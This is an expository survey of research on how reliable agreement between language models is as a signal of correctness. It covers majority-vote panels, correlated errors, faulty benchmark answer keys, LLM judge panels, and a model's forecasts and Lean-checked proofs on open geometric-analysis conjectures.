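Tieman and Markou tested panels of models on 90 AIME problems and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Their pool includes newer models such as GPT-5.6 and much older ones. Their majority rule gives an answer only if at least three of the five models agree. The table shows the results for ordinary panels, per 100 questions.

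| Test set | Right | Wrong | No majority | Share of majority answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 71.0 | 0.5 | 28.5 | 99% |
| GSM8K | 96.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.6 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 89% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.4 | 47.0 | 40.6 | 21% |

The AIME result supports Liu's and draws on far more panels and three times as many problems as in one year's set. When three of five models reached the same integer, they were almost never wrong. With the same rule and models from the same pool, a majority was wrong four times out of five on Humanity's Last Exam. Few of the models could answer these questions, and the fixed options made it easy for wrong answers to match. A research problem may be just as hard for the models, but it usually has no list of options.

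Tieman and Markou also found a way to choose a better panel without an answer key. They collected each model's replies to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how well the replies of two models compress together, after correcting for length and the characters used. Replies that share more structure compress better. The 200 panels with the most varied members gave slightly more correct majority answers than other panels of similar ability, and fewer wrong ones (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7). On AIME, the number of wrong answers fell from 0.5 to 0.2 per 100.

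Reasoning modes may make shared errors more likely. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. On free-form questions, the models gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning on as with it off. These results come from repeated samples of the same model. If different reasoning models also converge on the same wrong answers, $s$ in Liu's law would rise and a unanimous panel would be less reliable than Liu's figures imply.

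### Stopping after two models

Asking four models costs four times as much as asking one. Liu tested a cascade that first asks two models, accepts their answer if they agree, and asks the other two only if they don't.

| Test set | First two models only | All four | Cascade | Average number of models asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.1% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 2.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 2.2 |
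| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 3.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 3.4 |

The cascade was exactly as accurate as the full panel on all five sets. Once two of the four models agree, the other two can at most produce a tie, so querying them could hardly change the result.

The last two models could still change how much a user should trust the answer. If the first two say 12 and the last two both say 15, a user of the full panel sees that something is wrong, whereas the cascade has already stopped at 12. The cascade is a good way to save money, but anyone who wants the assurance of a unanimous panel has to pay for all four models.

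### A second model's surprise at an answer

A cheaper check has the second model read the first model's answer without solving the problem. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable the second model finds each token of the answer. With $P_v$ for the second model's probabilities and $T$ for the number of tokens, their cross-model perplexity is

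$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_v(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the second model gives to the answer's tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the perplexity is 1.2. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, the perplexity is 5.2, a sign that the answer may be wrong. The second model processes the whole answer in a single pass, without generating any text.

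Gorbett and Jana tested 15 pairs of small models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether the first model's answer was right.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First model's own perplexity | 0.533 |
| First model's own uncertainty (entropy) | 0.584 |
| Second model, asked whether the answer is true | 0.603 |
| Second model's uncertainty while reading | 0.621 |
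| Second model's perplexity while reading | 0.623 |
| Ten samples from the first model, compared by meaning | 0.728 |
| Second model solves the problem and the answers are compared | 0.898 |

Perplexity worked better on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter and the average AUROC was 0.73. In mathematics, a second model given the first model's faulty working will often assign a high probability to the wrong answer it leads to, just as the first model did. The second model avoids this if it solves the problem from scratch.

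The 0.898 needs careful interpretation because the second model was always the more accurate one. When Qwen2.5-7B, which got 90% right, checked a Llama model that got 37% right, comparing answers had an AUROC of 0.985, because Qwen's answers were almost an answer key. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which got 54% and 61% right, the AUROC was 0.815, slightly below the 0.828 from ten samples of Mistral alone. This fits Liu's finding that agreement between models of similar strength ranks answers no better than self-agreement. Gorbett and Jana did not test using a weaker model to check a stronger one, as anyone already using the best available model would have to do.

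### Learning how much weight to give each model

Weighting each model's vote by its measured accuracy, the simplest way to give stronger models more influence, did not help in Liu's study. It changed the results by at most 1.1 points on any test set. Weighting by confidence did no better with repeated samples from one model. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

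*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) trained a small network to decide which of three models to believe on each question. The network receives the similarity between the models' responses, their stated confidence and token probabilities, scores for the quality of their reasoning, and each model's past accuracy. The three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Kallem used 800 questions from each of four benchmarks for training and validation, and 200 more for testing.

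| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three models | 57.8% |
| Five samples from Llama-3-8B, majority vote | 61.3% |
| Best single model | 62.5% |
| Learned weighting | 68.2% |

The majority vote again did worse than the best single model, but the learned weighting did better and was also better calibrated. Among answers given 80% to 90% confidence, about 78% were right, compared with 65% for the best single model, and the Brier score improved by about 10%. These calibration figures are not specific to mathematics. In a simpler version of the system, removing the similarity between responses lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, more than removing any other kind of information, so the system still relied heavily on agreement.

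The gain on GSM8K is about 11 of 200 questions. The paper itself also calls for caution, because one of its case studies describes most of the models repeating a myth while two others gave careful answers, which is impossible with three models. Even if the results hold, the method needs hundreds of solved problems similar to the new ones and must be retrained for each new set of models.

### Agreement as a training reward

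Agreement can also replace the answer key in training. Liu had a small Qwen model write eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems, kept up to two per problem whose answers matched a target, and trained the model on them. The target was the model's own most common answer, the most common answer of three other small models, or the answer key. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

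| Model | Target | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Own most common answer | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Panel's answer | +4.5 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answer key | +5.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Own most common answer | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Panel's answer | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer key | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, training on the panel's answers produced about 80% of the improvement that training on the answer key did. The smaller model improved more with the panel's answers than with its own, perhaps because a weak model trained on its own answers repeats its mistakes. The larger model did about as well with either. Liu ran each experiment once, and the noise may be considerable. Noise might explain why, on GSM8K, the panel's answers gave the larger model four points more than the answer key did, although the key should work better.

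According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), when a model is trained for longer on its own majority answers, its accuracy can rise at first and then collapse as it learns to produce answers that agree with each other whether or not they are right. Some methods try to prevent this by ignoring weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) reports that such filtering improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by an average of 7.7% when the model wrote few solutions per problem. In another test, with 64 solutions per problem, where majorities are more reliable, the improvement was 0.7%.

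Wrong majorities do not necessarily ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether errors in the reward have something in common across whole batches of problems. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions would largely cancel out, while a mistake that recurs across many problems would be reinforced.

Training on agreement could also make a model's later agreement with the panel weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that has learned to reproduce the panel's answers will tend to share its mistakes. Liu did not measure error correlation after training, so the size of this effect is unknown.

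## Large surveys of which errors models share

A test of four or five models shows how often those models fail together, but not whether other models would fail together less often. To find out, researchers collect the answers of dozens or hundreds of models to the same questions. They use a grid to record which answers were correct, with a row for each model and a column for each question. From the grid they calculate the error correlation of every pair of models and count the questions that every model missed. If they also have the answers themselves, they can count how often two models gave the same wrong answer.

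All these counts depend on an answer key and a grading program. If either contains a mistake, every model that answered correctly can be marked wrong, which looks just like an error the models share.

### How often two wrong answers match

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, most of them through two public leaderboards that use MMLU questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both had missed.

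| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Wrong answers that would match by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Wrong answers that matched | 42% | 60% |

This match rate is the $c$ in Bayes' rule for two solvers that give the same answer. If two solvers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, raising $c$ from 1/3 to 0.60 lowers the chance that a shared answer is right from 87% to 79%.

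When both models in a pair answered a question wrong, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM gave the same answer more often than chance. Some of the pairs that matched most often are related, such as two Llama models from Meta that gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched on 99.9%, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

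More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On HELM, two models of average accuracy gave matching wrong answers about 60% of the time. This rose to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, whereas having the same developer added only two points. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added five points, a shared developer added seven, and a shared architecture added eight. Two strong models from different companies can therefore still make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also found this with a handful of models on GPQA.

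Faulty answer keys could explain part of why more accurate models agree more often when both are marked wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions in a four-option test, and the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that each know the right answer to 60% of the questions would then agree on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. Two models that each know 85% would agree on 55%, because many of the answers marked wrong would be the same right answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that MMLU has enough wrong labels to change how models rank.

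Shared mistakes also distort scores when researchers use a strong model's answers as the answer key. When Kim and colleagues did this, weaker models scored too high because some of their mistakes matched the strong model's and so counted as correct. Models better than the one supplying the key scored too low.

Both leaderboards use multiple-choice questions, and MMLU covers many subjects besides mathematics, so a match rate of 60% does not indicate how often two wrong integer answers to a contest problem would match.

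### Problems that every model misses

Chen's June 2026 survey includes open-ended mathematics. It covers 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models, and counts the problems that every model got wrong.

| Test | Models | Problems all missed | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH, hardest level | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
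| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA Diamond, no options | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

On MATH-500, the best single model got 83.6% of the problems right, and all 67 models were wrong on 5.2%. A statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.1%. Giving each of the 2,211 pairs its own correlation raised the prediction to just 2.3%. Chen also drew random groups of different sizes from the 67 models. The prediction was exact for groups of two and fell steadily further short as the groups got larger, as it would if there are some problems that every model gets wrong.

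The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how correlation is measured. The statistical model assumes that each language model has a hidden continuous score on each problem and fails below some threshold, so the correlation to use is the one between those scores. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary correlation between right and wrong marks, which is lower, and found a measured rate 32 times the prediction instead of 2.5 times. On the hardest level of MATH, the corrected ratio is 8.3, but it falls to 3.3 if the correlation is assumed to be the same as on MATH-500.

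### The same questions without options

GPQA Diamond had the lowest all-wrong rate in its usual multiple-choice form and the highest without the answer options. Chen removed the four options and asked 18 models to write their own answers to the same questions. For the models and questions used in both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% and the best model's from 91% to 77%. On 10 of the 79 questions, every model's written answer was wrong.

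Guessing accounts for much of the difference. If 18 models each pick one of four options at random, the chance that all of them miss is only 0.6%. A multiple-choice test can therefore have an all-wrong rate near zero even if it includes questions that no model can solve.

The all-wrong rate of 12.7% is less certain than its interval suggests, because no program can grade free-text answers in science reliably. Chen had five language models vote on whether each answer matched the key, and did not let a model grade its own answers. The rate would be 3.8% if one favourable vote were enough and 24.1% if all five models had to approve. It also covers only the 79 questions for which all 18 models produced a complete answer. The other 51 were harder on average, so including them would probably raise the rate.

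Multiple-choice options make it rare for every model to be wrong, because at least one model usually guesses right, but they also make wrong answers more likely to match. On an open-ended problem, a user should expect all the models to be wrong more often, but to agree on a wrong answer less often, unless one wrong answer is especially easy to reach.

### Reconciling 5.2% with 0.4%

All four models in Liu's panel gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500, or two of its 500 problems. Chen's higher rate of 5.2% includes every problem that all the models got wrong, even if their wrong answers differed.

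That difference in definition does not explain everything. Adding models to a group can lower its all-wrong rate but not raise it, because an added model may solve a problem that the others all got wrong. The vote among Liu's four models gave a wrong answer on 22 of the 500 problems, so all four were wrong on at most 22, or 4.4%. Chen's pool contains three of those four models and 64 others, so its all-wrong rate should be well below 4.4%.

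Qwen3-235B is in both studies. In Liu's experiment, it wrote 12 solutions to each of the 500 problems, and at least one was right on all but seven problems. Chen reports 17 problems from the same set that Qwen and 66 other models all failed to solve. Qwen must therefore have solved at least ten of those 17 in Liu's experiment. Luck might explain one or two, since Qwen had 12 attempts instead of one, but it probably doesn't explain ten that every other model in Chen's study also missed.

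Qwen's overall scores support the same conclusion. The majority of its 12 answers was wrong on 24 of Liu's 500 problems. Even if all 24 were among the 330 in Chen's survey, Qwen would have scored 92.7% on those, but no model in the survey scored above 83.6%. Taking the majority of 12 answers is usually a little more accurate than using a single answer, but probably not by nine points on such an easy set.

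Strict grading is the most likely cause. Liu used a program that recognizes symbolically equal expressions, while Chen matched the contents of the answer box. Answers in MATH are often expressions instead of integers, and simple matching rules can fail on them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes one such rule, which tidies up the formatting of both answers and checks for numerical equality only if both are plain numbers. It would reject $1/\sqrt{3}$ if the key has $\sqrt{3}/3$. If every model writes the correct answer in a different form from the key, the problem counts as one that no model can solve.

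Chen had already corrected a similar grading problem, in which an earlier program for extracting answers changed one Llama model's accuracy by 26 percentage points and the average model's by five. Chen acknowledges that the current rules may still mildly penalize wordy models.

Grading errors of this kind would also widen the gap between the measured all-wrong rate and the rate predicted from pairs of models, because they affect every model at once. If the ten problems that Qwen solved for Liu are grading errors, only seven of the 330 problems (2.1%) remain all-wrong. That matches the statistical model's original prediction, but regrading would also lower the correlations and therefore the prediction.

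The programming test is less open to this objection. Chen ran each program against test cases and kept only problems whose own reference solution passed. The measured all-wrong rate was still 3.1 times the prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.2. This estimate is based on only five problems, but it suggests that models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. It is still unclear how much more often they do so in mathematics.

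### Faulty answer keys

The standard mathematical benchmarks contain some wrong answer keys, which have the same effect as grading errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports wrong labels or badly written questions in fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K and SVAMP. In one SVAMP problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question asks how many he brought, and the answer key gives 9. A model that answers 6 gets no credit, and models that all answer 6 are counted as unanimously wrong.

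*KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 random problems from the GSM8K test set and examined those where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key. It found 11 wrong answers in the key and nine ambiguous questions. At that rate, the full set of 1,319 problems would include about 15 wrong keys and 12 ambiguous questions. Liu's four models agreed on an answer that didn't match the key for about 18 of the 1,319 problems, so most of those cases may be faults in the test. When the four models agree on a GSM8K problem, they may therefore be right even more often than the measured 98.5%.

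*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier revision of the set had missed. Many of their answer keys treat a constant percentage change, such as yearly depreciation, as a constant amount. The paper counts grading faults separately from wrong keys. The usual GSM8K grading program takes the last number in a reply as the answer, so it can mark a correct reply wrong if the reply ends with some other number.

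A formatting error can make an answer key wrong even when the mathematics behind it is right. In an OlympiadBench problem that *ASyMOB* (2025) cites, the solution is $y = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$, but a stray comma in the key turns it into two answers, $\frac{1}{2}$ and $\sqrt{x}$. The problem is from the subset of English, text-only competition problems. Liu's panel had its highest unanimous-error rate in mathematics on problems of this type, at 4.0% (27 problems). Some of these 27 errors may be correct answers in a different format from the key, as two of the panel's six unanimous errors on GPQA were.

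*ASyMOB* puts labelling and formatting errors in existing mathematical benchmarks at up to 5–10%, which would be enough to explain all of Chen's 5.2%. But wrong answer keys seem to be much rarer in MATH. Land and Bikel tested 114 models on a multiple-choice version of MATH that keeps the original answer key and takes its wrong options from the mistakes of more than 50 open models. If a key were wrong, the true answer would probably be among those "mistakes", and strong models would choose it. At the hardest level, only two of 1,285 problems showed this pattern. Two more problems had been excluded from the analysis because of ties or because every model gave the same answer.

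The method misses some faults. It flagged five of about 1,300 GSM8K problems, or 0.4%, compared with the 1.1% of keys reported as wrong in *KisMATH*. But even three times the rate it found for MATH would be far below 4% or 5%. The multiple-choice version keeps the same answer keys but removes the need to match expressions, so strict matching explains Chen's result better than faulty keys do.

### Using agreement to find faulty keys

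Land and Bikel's method turns the usual use of an answer key around and uses the models to check the key. On a sound question, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, and describes the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key as

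$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance is close to $c$ for a very weak model and close to $d$ for a very strong one. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. If the curve with $d = 0$ fits better, the best models are giving answers that differ from the key, and a person should check the key.

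They applied this to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, most of them tests in which a model picks the better of two or more replies. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, leaving out matters of taste, 95% had a wrong key. Ranking the questions only by how many models disagreed with the key gave 74%, because many models also miss questions that are merely hard. The method needs many models to be this precise. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, its precision was 98% with all 114 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

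GPT-5.4 decided which answer keys were really wrong after reading arguments from models on both sides. It might share the other models' mistakes. Removing it from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking, but that does not rule out a bias common to all of them.

The method went wrong on GPQA, where it flagged six questions even though two independent experts had confirmed every answer in the set. Weak models answered these questions almost at random, while strong models chose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel point out that one can't tell this apart from a wrong answer key by looking only at the pattern of answers.

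Measurements of how reliable agreement is can also become circular. If researchers deleted every question on which the models' answers unanimously contradict the answer key, the unanimous-error rate would fall to zero by definition. Someone therefore has to solve the disputed problems independently. This takes a few minutes for a school problem, but for a research problem it may be as hard as checking the models' work in the first place.

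### Models from different families

Users often choose a second model from another company, hoping its mistakes will differ, and in the surveys this helps a little. In Chen's comparison of 15 models on a mixture of easier tests, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

A lower correlation does not guarantee fewer joint errors. In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues published a study of how 15 open models judged fixed claims as true or false. The models came from five families and had 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims included simple facts, common misconceptions and statements about short texts. The researchers used two kinds of linear probe to read each verdict from the model's internal activations, then counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

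Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Two of the five families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixed pairs look worse, so the table leaves out these two models. The table splits the joint error into the part that independent errors would produce and the part due to correlation.

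| Probe | Pair | Error correlation | Joint error if independent | Added by correlation | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Difference of averages | Different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | Same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic regression | Different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

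Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint error, so even a sizeable cut in correlation lowers joint error by about one percentage point at best. Using a slightly less accurate model in the pair can cancel that gain. Joint error varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models a user picks matters much more than whether they come from different companies.

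Improving accuracy had a larger effect. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' written verdicts with the first kind of probe, joint errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from lower error rates, and the errors were no more independent than before.

These were yes-or-no judgments, and models with a reasoning mode had it switched off. Two models' answers can differ in more ways when they solve a mathematical problem. But the chance that both are wrong is calculated the same way, and that calculation favours the most accurate second model available over a weaker one from a more distant family.

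### Nine judges with two votes

Developers often use groups of language models to grade text, where no calculation can settle which grade is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. In three of the four tests, the judges read short passages and decided, for example, whether one statement follows from another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct label. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two replies.

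| Test | Average error correlation | Effective independent votes | Panel right | Best judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The effective votes are calculated with the same formula as for Liu's panels. On MNLI, more judges of the same kind would add little, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6 effective votes.

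The MNLI results also show that judges can all be wrong without being unanimous. Of 1,000 items, all nine judges were right on 290 and wrong on 51. On 29 of those 51 they chose the same wrong label, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels. The judges were therefore unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

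Whether two judges came from the same company was again a poor guide to whether their errors were independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the original nine were worth, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

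Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found that the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

### Diagnosing pupils' mistakes

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement between models with agreement between models and people in mathematics tutoring. Three models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, were given 100 excerpts from online lessons in which a pupil had answered wrongly, and had to identify the cause of each error. They could choose among five causes, such as a slip in carrying out a correct method or a gap in understanding, or answer that the excerpt didn't contain enough information.

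The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human labels. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.57 against the human labels, so voting did not bring them closer to those labels. A newer Gemini model with maximum reasoning scored 0.59, about the same as the best of the three.

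When the models disagreed with the human raters, they most often diagnosed a gap in understanding, whatever label the raters had chosen. They labelled 9% to 10% of cases as having too little information, compared with 21% for the human raters. In one excerpt, a pupil got two division steps right before the recording became unclear. The human raters gave no diagnosis, but all three models reported a gap in understanding.

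The human labels are less certain than a mathematical answer key. The two raters at first disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts, with a kappa of 0.59, and settled those cases by discussion. Cohn and colleagues also deliberately chose many excerpts of kinds that are hard to tell apart. The models might be right in some of the disputed cases, but their agreement is no evidence of that, because all three lean towards the same diagnosis. Deciding whether a gap in a written proof is harmless or fatal may carry a similar risk, since it also involves judging someone else's reasoning and doesn't produce a number that can be checked.

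## Forecasts and claimed proofs on open research problems

Open problems have no answer key, and their solutions are usually proofs. Comparing models' final answers works well on contest problems but is little help here, because an invalid proof can end with the same theorem as a valid one. If the question is whether a conjecture is true, two models that guess at random will agree half the time.

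For claimed proofs, agreement has to come from reviewers, human or model, who read the same proof and judge whether it holds. Formal checking can replace this agreement. If someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and the stated assumptions. A user who wants to know in advance which problems are worth giving to a model has only the model's own forecast.

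### A hundred conjectures in geometric analysis

In a November 2026 study, Khaitan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. Half had to be little known and half moderately known, and the model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. It stated a probability for each conjecture, then worked on all 100 until 1 September, searching the literature, running computations and using parallel copies as researchers and reviewers.

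Thirteen of the 100 problems did not count. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, though it had listed five of them as open. Three were not clear true-or-false statements, and in two cases the model's solution worked only because the question left out a condition. On the remaining 87, its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, or 10.3% (95% interval 5.5–18.5%).

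| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. But their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75% (23.5%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). The forecasts would therefore have helped a mathematician with time for only 17 problems choose which to try, although the model solved few of them.

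The ranking is less informative than the factor of 3.3 suggests. Lowering every forecast by 51 percentage points, with hindsight, would give a Brier score of about 0.087. Giving every problem the true average of 10.3% would score 0.093, almost as good.

Khaitan and colleagues trace many failures to the model mistaking a plausible reduction for a proof. The problem that received the 90% forecast was to find the exact index of a certain surface, which is the number of independent deformations that reduce its area. The model reduced the problem to a family of inequalities that it could not prove. It gave 85% to another index problem, which it reduced to finding the signs of two explicit quantities, but it could not determine them. Such a reduction can look like most of a proof even when the remaining step is as hard as the original problem. In another case, an inequality held by a comfortable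 margin in numerical tests, but the margin vanished at extreme parameter values. Ambiguous sources and outdated literature made other problems look easier than they were.

### Nine successes from six ideas

The nine solutions amount to about six independent successes, because two came from one compactness argument and three from one calculation with normal forms. Khaitan and colleagues resampled all 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, in groups of related problems, and got a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The model solved only one of the 46 moderately known conjectures, and its forecast for that one was 50%, the lowest allowed.

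The researchers also did not record how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked longer on problems it favoured, its forecasts partly caused its successes.

The choice of problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence. Anyone who rates many problems with some random error and keeps only those with high ratings will keep too many that they overrated. The gap between confidence and accuracy might be smaller on problems chosen by somebody else. Using such problems would also test the model's forecasts below 50%, which this study could not do. The study covers only one model and one field.

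The model's claims after attempting the problems were far more reliable than its forecasts. It claimed to have solved only 11 of the 92 open problems, after a separate copy of the model had reviewed each solution, and Lean accepted proofs of all 11 statements as written.

### What the Lean certificates assume

Khaitan and colleagues provide 13 Lean files, covering the nine solutions and four problems that did not count. The files contain no skipped steps and no axioms beyond the standard ones. But Lean's mathematical library lacks much of geometric analysis, so the files include some facts as explicit hypotheses. For instance, the file for a pair of problems about magnetic fields on curved spaces has a compactness theorem as a hypothesis, and the result is derived from it.

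The abstract mentions such assumptions for "a couple of questions", but the appendix describes them for eight of the nine solutions. The ninth includes standard formulas as definitions. Lean therefore verifies only that each conjecture follows if the assumed facts hold. Several of these facts are well-known theorems, so the remaining risk is mostly that a file states one of them incorrectly.

Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. To check this, one model translated each Lean statement back into English, and a second model compared the translation with the original problem. The second model found two discrepancies in earlier drafts and judged all 13 final versions faithful. Two of those 13 still do not state the intended conjecture, because the written problem was faulty.

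One of them concerns strictly convex functions $f$ of two variables that satisfy

$$\sum_{i,j} f^{ij} w_{ij} = 0, \qquad w = (\det D^2 f)^a$$

where $D^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives, $f^{ij}$ are the entries of its inverse and $w_{ij}$ are the second derivatives of $w$. The problem asserted that, under a completeness condition, $f$ must be quadratic for every $a$ outside a certain interval. The model chose $a = 0$. Then $w$ is 1 everywhere, its derivatives vanish, and the equation says nothing about $f$. The function $\frac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2) + x^4$ is a counterexample to the statement as written and leaves the real conjecture untouched.

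Some counterexamples can be checked with a calculator instead of Lean. According to one conjecture, the boundary of any convex body, weighted by a bell curve, measures less than 2 in every dimension. But the boundary of a nine-dimensional cube of half-width 2.4 measures $18\,e^{-1.44}\,\mathrm{erf}(1.2)^8 \approx 2.01$. The model found a counterexample to this conjecture while compiling the list, so the problem did not count towards the nine.

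### Claimed solutions to Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom's website catalogues. In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia, an agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 that the site still listed as open. Aletheia checks its own proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 responses passed this check. Experts could grade 200 of them:

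| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct for the statement as read, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

At least 63 of the 700 responses were right, so at most 637 were wrong. The check let through 137 wrong responses, which is at least 21.5% of all the wrong ones.

A much stricter reviewer would still accept many wrong proofs when correct ones are rare. Suppose 5% of a model's proofs are correct, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. Only 32% of the accepted proofs are then correct.

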